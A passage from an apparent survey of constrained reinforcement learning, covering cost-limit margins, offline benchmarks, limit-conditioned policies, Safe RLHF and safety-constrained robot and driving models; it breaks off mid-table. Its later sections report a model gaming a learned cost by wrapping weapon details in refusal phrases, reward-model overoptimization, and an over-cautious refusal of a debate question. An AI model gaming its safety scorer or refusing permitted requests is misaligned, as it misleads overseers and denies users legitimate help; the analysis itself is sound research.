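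Much of Canary's caution comes from Cantelli's inequality, which must hold for every possible distribution of costs. On PointGoal, all 30 seeds ended slightly outside the Cantelli constraint, yet on average only 1.1% of episodes exceeded the cost limit. Assuming a bell curve would allow a smaller multiple of the standard deviation, but it would be dangerous because it greatly underestimates how often episodes exceed the limit. The limit was typically five standard deviations above the mean, and a bell curve would put only about 3 episodes in 10 million above it. The actual rate was about 30,000 times higher.

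### Training against a tighter limit

A simpler remedy is to train with a lower limit than the one required. An average cost of at most 2.5 guarantees a tail cost of at most 25, though a smaller reduction may be enough. In a single-seed test by Tetteh and Fleming, SAC-Lagrangian met a tail limit of 25 on HalfCheetah when trained with an average limit of 10. Its return was 1,693, compared with OQ-SAC's average of 2,868. PPO-Lagrangian missed the tail limit on the same task even when trained with an average limit of 5.

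A safety margin can also cover errors in measuring the average. Lim and Yoo (2026) faced this problem in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, where they trained on thousands of simulated copies of the arena at once. Each copy ran for only ten steps between policy updates, so there was often no complete episode to measure. Lim and Yoo started groups of copies at different points in the 1,000-step episode and added up the groups' average costs to estimate the cost of a whole episode.

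To allow for sampling error, they added a margin to the estimate:

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2S^2\log(2/\delta)}{E}} + \frac{7R\log(2/\delta)}{3(E-1)}.$$

Here $E$ is the number of copies, $S$ is the standard deviation of their estimates and $R$ is the highest possible estimate. A second correction, $\varepsilon_n$, allows for copies that reached their current positions under older policies. If the estimated cost plus both corrections is within the limit, the true average cost is also within the limit with probability at least $1-\delta$. This assumes that $\varepsilon_n$ is large enough, which the learned version can't guarantee.

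Suppose $S = 100$, $R = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The margin is 10.4 with 2,000 copies and 1.8 with 32,000, so the agent effectively trains with a limit of 14.6 in the first case and 23.2 in the second.

Lim and Yoo trained CPO with and without the two corrections on their version of PointGoal1, using a cost limit of 25 and eight seeds. Each cell shows return, with cost in brackets.

| Copies | Without margin | With margin | Return lost |
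|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14.6 (27.1) | 7.6 (13.9) | 48% |
| 4,000 | 17.3 (26.3) | 13.4 (20.0) | 22% |
| 8,000 | 21.2 (27.0) | 18.8 (21.2) | 11% |
| 16,000 | 23.1 (25.7) | 22.3 (22.7) | 3% |
| 32,000 | 23.8 (25.1) | 23.4 (23.1) | 2% |

Within each row, the margin lowers both cost and return along the agent's measured frontier. With 2,000 copies, return falls by 0.53 for each unit reduction in cost, compared with 0.19 for 32,000 copies. The improvement down the table comes partly from smaller margins and partly from better learning with more data. Using the 32,000-copy agent in 60% of episodes and parking in the rest would give a return of about 14.1 at a cost of 13.9. The 2,000-copy agents had a return of 7.6 at that cost, so the learner accounts for much of their lost return.

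*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a margin to keep average cost within the limit during and after training. Its algorithm samples many plausible models of the environment and requires the policy to meet a tightened limit in all of them. With high probability, at least one model is close enough to the real environment that the true expected cost meets the original limit in every training episode.

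The margin in the proof grows with the square of the episode length, so it would be very large for a 1,000-step task unless the closest model was almost exact. The practical version uses an ensemble of neural networks. On a remote-controlled race car, it kept average cost within the limit throughout online training in three runs.

Both of these margins protect the average. Neither guarantees anything about the worst tenth of episodes.

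### Limits after every history and at the peak

Other limits apply within an episode. In the table below, each limit guarantees one thing and leaves other kinds of harm possible.

| What must stay within the limit | Meaning of the guarantee | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | Costs average out over many episodes | One episode in ten has ten times the allowed cost |
| CVaR at 0.1 | The worst tenth of episodes averages within the limit | One episode in a hundred has ten times the allowed cost |
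| Share of episodes over the limit | Bad episodes are rare | A bad episode has an extremely high cost |
| Expected future cost after every history | The outlook is acceptable from every situation the agent reaches | The agent is unlucky afterwards |
| Running total at every step | No episode exceeds the limit | Every episode uses the full allowance |
| Peak cost | No single step is too harmful | Many smaller harms add up |

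*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) studies limits on expected future cost after every history. Under a limit on average cost, a delivery robot could enter a crowded aisle with a high risk of collision because its other trips were safe. A per-history limit would also require the risk from that point on to be acceptable.

An agent may need memory to act optimally under such a limit, although it doesn't in an ordinary CMDP. In an example from Gan and Mandal, an agent starts in one of two places with equal probability, then moves to the same third place. There it can either take an action with a reward and cost of 1 or do nothing. The limit on future cost is 0 from the first starting place and 1 from the second. Without memory of where it started, the agent must always do nothing to stay within both limits. With memory, it can collect the reward whenever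 it started in the second place, which is half the time. Gan and Mandal proved that finding a memoryless policy that is even nearly optimal is NP-hard, but gave an efficient algorithm for policies with memory.

A peak limit caps the cost of the most harmful step. It makes sense when cost measures severity, such as the force of an impact. In Safety Gym, where each step has a cost of 0 or 1, a peak limit of 0.5 would forbid all unsafe steps, while a limit of 1 would allow a thousand of them.

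Ordinary multiplier methods can also fail with peak limits. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions. Stopping earns a reward of 4 at no cost and ends the episode. Continuing earns 8 at a cost of 0.5 and leads to the same choice again. The discount factor is 0.9. If the agent stops with probability $p$ at each step, its expected peak cost is $(1-p)/2$. Under a limit of 0.4, the best choice is $p = 0.2$, with a return of 25.7. The lowest upper bound on the return from any multiplier is 64.8, so the duality gap is 39.1.

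The gap depends on the agent having no memory. If it chose at random before the episode either to always continue, with probability 0.8, or to stop at once, it would earn exactly 64.8 with an expected peak of 0.4. However, four episodes in five would still have a peak of 0.5, above the limit. The same is true of the best policy without memory, because this version of the constraint limits only the average peak. To keep every episode's peak at or below 0.4, the agent would have to stop immediately every time, for a return of 4.

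## One policy for many cost limits: the offline benchmark and limit-conditioned agents

Spoor and colleagues needed 2,480 training runs to measure trade-off curves for eight tasks. A policy that takes the cost limit as an input could trace a whole curve after one training run, and its user could change the limit later. A self-driving car, for example, might use a looser limit on an empty highway than in a crowded city. Researchers have tested most of these policies on recorded behaviour, using a benchmark whose plots and scores are easy to misread.

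### Learning from recordings

In offline safe learning, the agent learns only from recorded episodes, so it can't cause harm during training, but it also can't try an action to see what happens. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard benchmark, DSRL, which has more than 75,000 episodes from 38 tasks. Of these tasks, 21 come from Safety-Gymnasium, eight come from Bullet-Safety-Gym (a similar suite with shorter episodes), and nine are driving tasks in the MetaDrive simulator.

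Liu and colleagues made the recordings by training CPO, several Lagrangian methods and other algorithms while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit. They then merged the episodes and removed some of those with similar costs and returns.

They plot each episode as a dot, with its cost on the horizontal axis and its return on the vertical axis. The upper edge of this cloud resembles a return–cost frontier but can lie above it, because the edge consists of the luckiest episodes and a frontier describes averages over episodes. Suppose the warehouse shortcut has a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 100 in the other half. Its average cost is 50, but half its dots appear at a cost of 0 and a return of 10, where the true frontier has a return of only 3. The edge can also be too low, because the recorded agents may not have found the best policies.

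### What an average over three limits hides

DSRL's return score is 0 for the lowest recorded return on a task and 1 for the highest. Its cost score is the agent's cost divided by the limit. Liu and colleagues tested agents at limits of 20, 40 and 80 on Safety-Gymnasium tasks and at 10, 20 and 40 on the others. They averaged the scores over the three limits and counted an agent as safe if its average cost score was below 1.

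This average doesn't show how return changes with the cost limit. An agent that scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 at the three limits has the same average return as one that scores 0.5 at all of them. The average can also hide violations. An agent with a cost of 30 at every limit has cost scores of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, which average 0.875, so it counts as safe even though it exceeds the tightest limit by 50%.

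This happened on PointGoal1, where behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, had an average cost score of 0.95 and Liu and colleagues marked it as safe. Since behaviour cloning isn't given the limit, its cost should be the same at all three limits, about 33, which is 63% above the tightest one. On Safety-Gymnasium tasks, any agent whose behaviour doesn't depend on the limit passes this test if its cost is below 34.3.

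### Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization

The simplest way to condition a policy on the limit is to add the limit to its observations. The network then has to infer how behaviour should change between the limits it trained on. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced CCPO, a method that helps the network do this. CCPO learns by acting in the environment rather than from DSRL's recordings.

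1. Three agents collect data, with limits of 20, 40 and 60.
2. Critics learn to predict future return and cost as $Q(s,a \mid d) = \psi(s,a)^\top z(d)$. The features $\psi$ depend on the situation and the action, and $z$ depends only on the limit, so data from one limit can improve predictions at another.
3. For each of many limits, including ones that no agent used, the program solves a small convex problem to find a multiplier $\lambda_d$ and a temperature $\eta_d$. It then computes better action probabilities, proportional to $\pi(a \mid s,d)\exp\bigl[(Q_R - \lambda_d Q_C)/\eta_d\bigr]$.
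4. A single policy network, with the limit as an input, learns to imitate these improved probabilities.

The third step relies on predicted cost, so a biased cost critic can shift the effective limit, as Hogewind and colleagues found with Safe SLAC. Yao and colleagues prove that the possible violation shrinks as the number of training limits grows, assuming that $z$ is close to a polynomial in the limit. A corner in the frontier makes this assumption less accurate. The warehouse robot's best returns at limits of 20, 40 and 60 are 8, 9.33 and 10. A parabola through these points predicts 7.1 at a limit of 10, where the true value is 5.5. All three training limits are at or above the corner, so the parabola doesn't capture the steep stretch below it.

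Yao and colleagues tested the policy at cost limits from 10 to 70 in steps of 5. The table shows average return and, in brackets, the average amount by which cost exceeded the limit. "Blended TRPO" combines TRPO-Lagrangian policies trained separately at 20, 40 and 60.

| Task | CCPO | SAC-Lagrangian with the limit as an input | Blended TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 711 (0.6) | 774 (5.3) | 699 (4.5) |
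| Car-Circle | 406 (1.6) | 332 (12.2) | 461 (7.8) |
| Drone-Circle | 631 (0.3) | 694 (13.2) | 381 (6.6) |
| Drone-Run | 459 (0.2) | 356 (8.7) | 462 (48.0) |
| Ant-Run | 661 (3.1) | 616 (8.5) | 630 (0.2) |

CCPO stayed closest to the limit on four of the five tasks. The blend stayed closer on Ant-Run, which contradicts Yao and colleagues' statement that every baseline generalised poorly on the three harder tasks. Both parts of CCPO's design matter. On Drone-Circle, for example, removing the split critic lowered return from 631 to 426 and raised the average excess from 0.3 to 8.7.

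The blend is a weak substitute for training a separate policy for each limit. For a limit of 30, it gives equal weight to the policies for 20 and 40. For a limit of 10, it uses 1.5 times the policy for 20 minus 0.5 times the policy for 40. Negative weights can't be probabilities, so the blend must be combining the policies' actions, which can steer a robot into an obstacle that both policies avoid. On Drone-Run, the blend's average excess was 60 at limits without their own policy and 48 over all limits.

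Choosing one of the trained policies at random before each episode would avoid this problem. If the policies for 20 and 40 meet their limits, an equal mixture has an average cost of at most 30. Yao and colleagues didn't test this, and their measure might penalise it, because they define violation for a single episode and half the episodes would have a cost of about 40. Using six separately trained TRPO policies instead of three lowered the blend's average excess from 16.7 to 12.5 on four tasks, still far above CCPO's 0.7. These results show that blending actions works badly, but they are little evidence of how well the separately trained policies perform at their own limits.

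### The Constrained Decision Transformer

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), a 2023 method by several of the researchers behind DSRL, treats control as a prediction problem. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how CDT works and proposes a successor.

During training, the program labels every step of a recorded episode with the return and cost still to come. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, learns to predict the recorded action from these labels and the recent states and actions. To use the trained network, a user chooses a target return and a target cost. After each step, the program reduces these targets by the reward and cost just received. The user can request safer behaviour without retraining by lowering the initial cost target. Because the recordings cover a wide range of costs,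 training isn't restricted to a short list of cost limits, as it is in CCPO.

With unlimited data and a perfect network, CDT's policy for a target $F$ is

$$\pi_F(a \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(F \mid s,a)}{P(F \mid s)},$$

where $\beta$ is the recorded behaviour and $P$ is the probability of hitting the target exactly. This formula has trouble with luck. Suppose the recordings contain each warehouse route equally often and the shortcut's cost is 0 or 100, as before. If someone asks for a return of 10 and a cost of 0, only lucky shortcut episodes match. CDT therefore always takes the shortcut, and its average cost is 50.

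Bai and colleagues bound the gap between the targets and the actual averages by a constant times

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

Here $H$ is the episode length, $\alpha$ is the smallest share, across starting states, of recorded episodes that match the target, and $\varepsilon$ is the chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result. With 1,000 steps, a match in 1% of episodes and one unusual result per million steps, the expression equals 102, which is far too loose to guarantee a cost limit of 20. As printed, the cost inequality also bounds only how far cost can fall below the target. Users need a bound on how far it can rise above the target, which a similar proof would probably give.

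Bai and colleagues emphasise $\alpha$ and recommend steering training towards rare, safe, high-return episodes. In the warehouse example, however, one episode in six matches the target and the problem is chance, so more recordings of the same kind wouldn't help. DSRL's results fit this explanation. CDT's average cost scores were between 1.57 and 1.68 on the four Button tasks, which have moving obstacles, and Liu and colleagues note that CDT performs poorly in highly random environments.

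CDT's compliance also changed when Bai and colleagues ran the published code with its recommended settings. On PointPush2 the cost score rose from 0.65 to 1.69, while on PointGoal1 it fell from 1.12 to 0.78. Returns changed much less, by 0.02 and 0.07.

### Adding a penalty to the transformer

RCDT, Bai and colleagues' successor to CDT, changes CDT's training in three ways. It gives more weight to recorded episodes with high return and low cost, rewards actions for which a critic predicts higher return, and penalizes predicted future cost. A learned multiplier sets the size of the penalty.

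The weighting could make the luck problem worse, since lucky episodes have high return and low cost. The cost critic helps counter this because it learns the average outcome of an action. On Hopper, CDT had a return score of 0.61 and a cost score of 0.22. Adding the weighting and the reward critic raised these to 0.80 and 0.54. Adding the penalty then lowered the cost score to 0.45 and left the return score unchanged.

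The multiplier responds to one fixed reference cost per dataset, whatever limit the user later chooses. A low reference could therefore make the agent too cautious at loose limits, flattening its reward–cost curve. Bai and colleagues report averages over the three limits, which can't show whether this happened.

RCDT's results also depend on the recorded episodes. When Bai and colleagues kept only the 60% of Hopper episodes with the lowest returns, RCDT's return score fell from 0.80 to 0.46 and its cost score rose to 0.74. On HalfCheetah, the same cut raised CDT's cost score from 0.04 to 1.64 and RCDT's from 0.08 to 0.75. An offline agent's trade-off curve can therefore be low because of its data, not just its task or learning algorithm.

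### Tracking the remaining allowance

BCRL, the method in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026), first learns the lowest future cost possible after each action, ignoring reward. It then learns to earn reward using only actions whose lowest future cost fits within the remaining allowance. The allowance is an input to the policy, so a user sets the limit by choosing the starting allowance. BCRL uses neither multipliers nor target returns.

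Simply subtracting costs from the allowance doesn't work when outcomes are random. Suppose a delivery robot has an allowance of 20 and enters an aisle that is equally likely to be clear or crowded. The lowest possible future cost is 5 if it is clear and 25 if it is crowded, an average of 15. In the crowded aisle, no action fits an allowance of 20. BCRL instead carries forward the spare 5 and adds it to the lowest cost from the new position:

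$$\delta' = V_C^*(s') + \frac{\delta - Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the old allowance, $Q_C^*$ is the lowest future cost after the action, and $V_C^*$ is the lowest future cost from the new state. Ignoring discounting, the new allowance is 10 in a clear aisle and 30 in a crowded one. The average is still 20, so some action is always available and the expected total meets the limit. The proof requires exact cost estimates, but BCRL must learn its estimates from recordings.

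The rule can reduce return because it forbids occasional risks that an average limit would allow. If the warehouse robot chooses its route in one decision, BCRL rules out every route with a cost above the limit, so the robot loses the extra return from mixing routes. Its measured frontier would rise in steps even with perfect learning. The losses should be smaller in tasks where risk builds up over many small decisions. In a grid world with a known optimum, BCRL met both cost limits and lost only a little return, and the loss shrank as movement became less random.

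On DSRL, BCRL's average cost score was below 1 on all 38 tasks. On the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, CDT had a higher average return score than BCRL (0.54 compared with 0.38), but its average cost score was 1.06. BCRL's return score was only slightly higher than the 0.34 that Liu and colleagues obtained by imitating safe episodes alone.

Brahmanage and Kumar also trained agents on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait. BCRL came within 555 metres of another vessel in 26% of tests and reached its goal in 88%. CAPS, another limit-conditioned method, had 23% close encounters and 73% success. LSPC had 17% close encounters and 23% success, and CCAC had 11% close encounters but never reached the goal. Using CAPS in half of the tests and CCAC in the other half would match LSPC's encounter rate with about 36% success, so LSPC was below the frontier. The other ships replayed their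 recorded routes and didn't react to the agent, so these rates may differ in real traffic.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar check to agents that adapt to new tasks without changing their weights. Such an agent reads a history of its earlier episodes and adjusts its behaviour as the history grows. For each candidate action, the Q-Barrier shield compares the remaining allowance $B$ with the highest future cost predicted by several critics, $\hat Q_C^+$. When the possible actions can be listed, it multiplies each action's probability by

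$$\exp\bigl(-\max(0,\ \hat Q_C^+ - B)\bigr)$$

and rescales the results to add up to one. An action that fits the allowance keeps its weight, and one that overspends by 2 keeps 14% of it.

After a short adaptation period, the shield earned more return than an earlier safe method on four of five benchmarks, with equal or lower average cost on all five. When Kwon and colleagues varied the limit, the shield earned the highest cumulative return on four benchmarks and met most of the limits. Most violations came at limits near zero, which even a small cost can exceed. One possible cause is that an action with a predicted cost of 1 still keeps 37% of its weight when no allowance is left. However, a stricter version that removes overspending actions gave similar results in most environments, so critic errors may matter more. In the worst case, prediction errors of 0.01 per step add up to 10 units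 of allowance over 1,000 steps.

### One policy against separate training

Some of the methods that Bai and colleagues compared with RCDT need a new model for each cost limit. BCQ-Lagrangian adds a learned multiplier to a standard offline algorithm, and TraC imitates recorded episodes that it classes as desirable. The table shows average return scores, with cost scores in brackets. BCRL's scores come from Brahmanage and Kumar's own tests and are averaged here over the same tasks.

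| Method | Models | Safety-Gymnasium, 17 tasks | Bullet-Safety-Gym, 8 tasks | MetaDrive, 9 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lagrangian | one per limit | 0.58 (3.59) | 0.73 (3.11) | 0.54 (2.05) |
| TraC | one per limit | 0.46 (0.93) | 0.61 (0.56) | 0.53 (0.54) |
| CDT | one for all limits | 0.55 (1.09) | 0.61 (0.77) | 0.40 (0.95) |
| RCDT | one for all limits | 0.59 (0.95) | 0.63 (0.68) | 0.69 (0.71) |
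| BCRL | one for all limits | 0.47 (0.57) | 0.58 (0.67) | 0.69 (0.81) |

On average, a single policy can evidently compete with separate training. RCDT had higher returns than TraC in all three suites, though its average cost score was above 1 on five of the 34 tasks, compared with four for TraC. The comparison leaves out the four Button tasks, where CDT had exceeded the limit in DSRL's tests. Separate training still did better on some tasks, such as BallCircle, where TraC had a return score of 0.69 and a cost score of 0.66, while RCDT had 0.59 and 0.95.

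CCPO's results give a rough idea of what one policy loses at a particular limit. On Ant-Run, the published averages imply that TRPO agents earned returns of about 685 to 712 at the three limits they trained for, while CCPO earned about 663, or 3% to 7% less, and exceeded the limits by more. The TRPO figure is a range because the list of 13 test limits implies that ten were unseen, but some of the averages fit nine better. On Ball-Circle and Drone-Run, by the same calculation, CCPO did better on both return and cost.

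These differences may come from the algorithms rather than from sharing one policy. CCPO and TRPO learn in different ways, and RCDT and TraC use different networks and training objectives. Agents trained separately at tight limits sometimes fail to learn the task at all. Sharing could help there because the policy can learn to walk or find goals from data with looser limits. Testing the effect of sharing would require training the same algorithm with one shared policy and with a separate policy for each limit, then publishing the return and cost at each limit.

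## Language models and agents trained under a cost limit

Researchers have also used learned multipliers to train language models and robots that run on them. The language model is the policy, each action is a token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is usually one response to one prompt. The mathematics stays the same, but the cost often comes from another neural network that scores the response. Few of these studies vary only the cost limit, so most of their evidence about the slope of the trade-off curve is indirect.

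### Safe RLHF: separate labels for help and harm

Developers often adapt a language model to its users with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training raises the scores that the reward model gives the language model's responses. A single comparison mixes judgements of helpfulness and safety, which can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a complete answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer.

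Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collected the two judgements separately:

1. Annotators mark each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm such as violence, financial crime and privacy violations.
2. They rank responses to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. A reward model learns the helpfulness ranking, and a cost model learns the harmlessness ranking and the safety labels.
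4. PPO with a learned multiplier raises the average reward while trying to keep the average cost within a limit.

Annotators agreed with one another in 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 67% of safety comparisons, but in only 62% when they had to give one overall preference.

For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful response, the cost model $C$ minimises

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(s_w C(y_w)\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(s_l C(y_l)\bigr),$$

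where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $s$ is $+1$ for an unsafe response and $-1$ for a safe one. The first term ranks the pair. The other two place the border between safe and unsafe at zero, so a cost of 2 corresponds to an 88% probability that the response is unsafe.

Costs can therefore be negative, unlike in Safety Gym, where a parked robot adds no cost. A refusal with a cost of −10 offsets a harmful answer with a cost of 10, so a limit of zero on the average could permit harm in half of all responses. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but switched to the average because standard algorithms can't easily enforce the stricter condition. They used a limit of 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

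The multiplier update also differs from the ordinary one:

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(J_C - d).$$

This keeps $\lambda$ positive without resetting it at zero. However, the change in $\lambda$ is roughly $\alpha\lambda^2(J_C-d)$, so for the same excess cost, a multiplier of 0.1 grows about a hundred times more slowly than a multiplier of 1. A model that has been safe for a long time could become harmful again well before the penalty recovers.

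Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small model that follows instructions, in three rounds. In each round they collected new labels on the latest model's responses and retrained the reward and cost models. Before the second and third rounds, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers. According to human labels, the share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

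In human evaluators' comparisons, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points above Alpaca's for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gaps mean evaluators would prefer its responses about 89% and 80% of the time, respectively. In GPT-4's comparisons, the gaps were 245 and 268 points.

Alpaca was clearly far below the frontier, since another model of the same size was both safer and more helpful. These results don't give the frontier's slope, because the prompts, the labels, the starting model and several training settings changed between rounds along with the cost limit.

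*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee safety, and builds on it to add a guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead leaves the language model's weights unchanged and applies the reward–cost trade-off while the model generates text.

### The learned multiplier against seven fixed weights

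In the first round, Dai and colleagues also trained models with the weight on cost fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with Alpaca's. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Safe RLHF did better than either.

Theory would predict a smaller gap between a learned multiplier and a fixed weight. Once a learned multiplier settles, a fixed weight of the same size has the same optimal policies, so a large gap must come from how training proceeds. One possible reason is that a learned multiplier can be high while the model is unsafe and then fall, which leaves the rest of training for helpfulness.

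Another possible reason is the penalty that discourages the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Safe RLHF splits this penalty between reward and cost, then divides the whole objective by $1+\lambda$, so the penalty's strength stays the same whatever the multiplier is. The fixed-weight objective isn't divided this way, so if those runs used the same drift penalty, it was about 50 times weaker relative to the rest of the objective at a weight of 100 than in Safe RLHF. That could exaggerate the failures at high weights, but it can't explain the gap at a weight of 1, where the two objectives match.

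Dai and colleagues report no repeated runs for this comparison, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The failures at the extremes still show that helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted on these prompts.

### Refusal as a way to meet the limit

A language model can avoid giving harmful responses by refusing to answer. If Alpaca refused prompts at random, it would have to refuse 95% of them to reduce its rate of harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45%. But a language model can read each prompt and refuse only the dangerous ones.

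Suppose 90 of 100 prompts are harmless and 10 are dangerous. Every answer earns a reward of 1, and answering a dangerous prompt has a cost of 1. A model that can tell the prompts apart can reach zero cost by refusing the 10 dangerous ones, which loses 10 units of reward, while a model that can't must refuse everything and lose all 100. The first model would stay mostly helpful even with a cost limit of zero, because most of the reward comes from prompts that carry no cost.

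*BeaverTails* (2023) gives this explanation some support. In that dataset, which has the same kind of separate labels, the helpfulness reward had no significant correlation with the safety label. But a correlation across many prompts can be near zero even if helpfulness and safety conflict strongly on the dangerous ones, as they did in the serial-killer example.

The large rise in helpfulness also makes it unlikely that Safe RLHF simply taught the model to refuse. Still, many of the evaluation prompts are about harm, and Dai and colleagues don't report how often the model refuses harmless requests. They also instructed GPT-4 to give credit for politeness, detail and engagement, so a long, sympathetic refusal could score higher for helpfulness than a short answer.

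One of Dai and colleagues' examples looks like excessive caution. When asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, the second-round model gave some arguments, and the third-round model refused. They count the second-round answer as a successful attack, though a student preparing for a debate might consider the refusal a loss.

### Gaming a learned cost

A language model can find responses that the cost model wrongly rates as acceptable. This problem doesn't arise in Safety Gym, where the simulator directly detects whether a robot has hit a vase. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied the same problem for rewards in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold-standard" model in place of human judges. They found that optimising an imperfect reward model too far can reduce true quality.

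One response from Safe RLHF's first-round model fits this pattern. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, the model refused at the start and end of its answer but described suitable weapons in between. The refusal phrases may have lowered the predicted cost without removing the harm. Dai and colleagues instead treat such answers as an intermediate stage of learning to be both helpful and harmless, which is also plausible.

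Gaming the cost model can't account for most of the measured improvement, because the final 2.45% share of harmful responses comes from human labels. Human labels were also needed to measure so small a share, since the third-round cost model misclassified 14% of its test responses, nearly six times that share. Collecting new labels in every round probably helped, because each new cost model could learn from the latest language model's mistakes.

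Harmlessness improved much less when Dai and colleagues used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost than when they used the combined ranking and classification model.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used limits to stop training from pushing imperfect rewards too far. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's wording matched a reference reply, and the other whether its reply had the same intent, such as asking a question.

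To find the limits, they trained models on each reward alone and recorded the reward value at which a separate evaluation score stopped rising. They then fitted a surface to the results from both sets of runs and took its highest point, which gave a different pair of limits because the two rewards are correlated. These limits worked better than the separate ones. The evaluation score averaged other automatic measures of text quality, so it was also a substitute for human judgement.

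Moskovitz and colleagues then moved the limits by 10% in each direction, with five seeds per setting. They tested this on the method that required rewards to match the limits and otherwise kept the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2. Lower limits gave faster early progress but a lower final score. Higher limits also gave a worse result, because the model kept raising rewards that no longer tracked quality.

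Loosening a robot's cost limit can't reduce its best achievable return, but with an imperfect learned score, moving the limit in either direction can reduce the quality that people care about. The first procedure for finding the right limits needed ten preliminary runs. A second adjusted the limits during a single, longer run, but it sometimes settled on limits that were only locally optimal.

### Robots that follow spoken-style instructions

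Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained one in simulated homes using learned multipliers. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. It incurred costs for getting stuck in corners, hitting obstacles that had gone out of view, damaging fragile items, knocking over precariously placed objects and touching dangerous equipment.

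The table compares it with FLaRe, a reinforcement learning method with no cost limit, and FLaRe-RS, which presumably adds a fixed penalty through reward shaping. Each cell shows the share of successful episodes, with cost in brackets.

| Task | SafeVLA | FLaRe | FLaRe-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 86.5% (1.9) | 82.2% (12.4) | 75.0% (4.8) |
| Pick up an object | 92.8% (0.4) | 91.2% (7.1) | 91.8% (7.5) |
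| Find and pick up | 63.7% (8.1) | 60.5% (43.4) | 45.0% (18.2) |

SafeVLA had higher success and lower cost than both alternatives on every task, so both alternatives were below the reward–cost frontier. On the combined task, a policy that used FLaRe in 19% of episodes and stayed still in the rest would match SafeVLA's cost but succeed only 11% of the time, so refusing to move can't explain SafeVLA's advantage.

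The paper's main result, an 83.58% reduction in cost, is calculated from the total cost of the three tasks, so it depends mostly on the combined task. Cost fell by 85% for finding objects and 95% for picking them up.

SafeVLA was probably below the frontier too. *ShieldVLA* (2026) reports 57% lower cost and a success rate 0.13 higher than SafeVLA's, on average across five benchmarks. It learns which situations are still safe, pursues reward there, and concentrates on recovery near unsafe ones, rather than trading reward against cost everywhere. Its training signal comes from a vision-language model that scores safety using written criteria. *SafeDojo* (2026) also uses learned costs, which a video model predicts for the robot's possible future actions. Such signals remove the need to program a cost for every kind of accident, but they bring back the risk that the policy will game them.

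### Combining reward and cost in GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common method for training reasoning models. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This avoids training a separate network to predict rewards.

The division can distort a multiplier, as Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, showed. If the program adds up reward and cost before dividing, the influence of cost relative to reward is

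$$\frac{\lambda_C\,\sigma_C}{\lambda_R\,\sigma_R},$$

where $\lambda_C$ and $\lambda_R$ are their weights and $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_R$ their standard deviations within the group. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, cost should have a ninth of reward's influence. If costs vary five times as much as rewards, it has five-ninths. If they vary a fifth as much, it has one forty-fifth.

Girgis and colleagues instead standardise reward and cost separately before combining them, so the ratio of cost's influence to reward's is always $\lambda_C/\lambda_R$. As with the gradient scaling of Stooke and colleagues, the multiplier no longer equals the slope of the frontier, but raising the multiplier has a more predictable effect.

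They tested both versions in a grid world where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. They set a 1% limit for each type of violation and used five seeds. Combining the signals first drove both violation rates close to zero, even though the learned multipliers were small. Standardising first let the rates rise towards the limit and gave more consistent results across seeds.

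They then trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to plan driving routes. The constraints required 99% of plans to avoid at-fault collisions, 99% to stay in the drivable area and 99% to go in the right direction. The results below come from the real scenes in a test set chosen for difficulty.

| Method | No at-fault collision | In drivable area | Right direction | Progress | Overall score |
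|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
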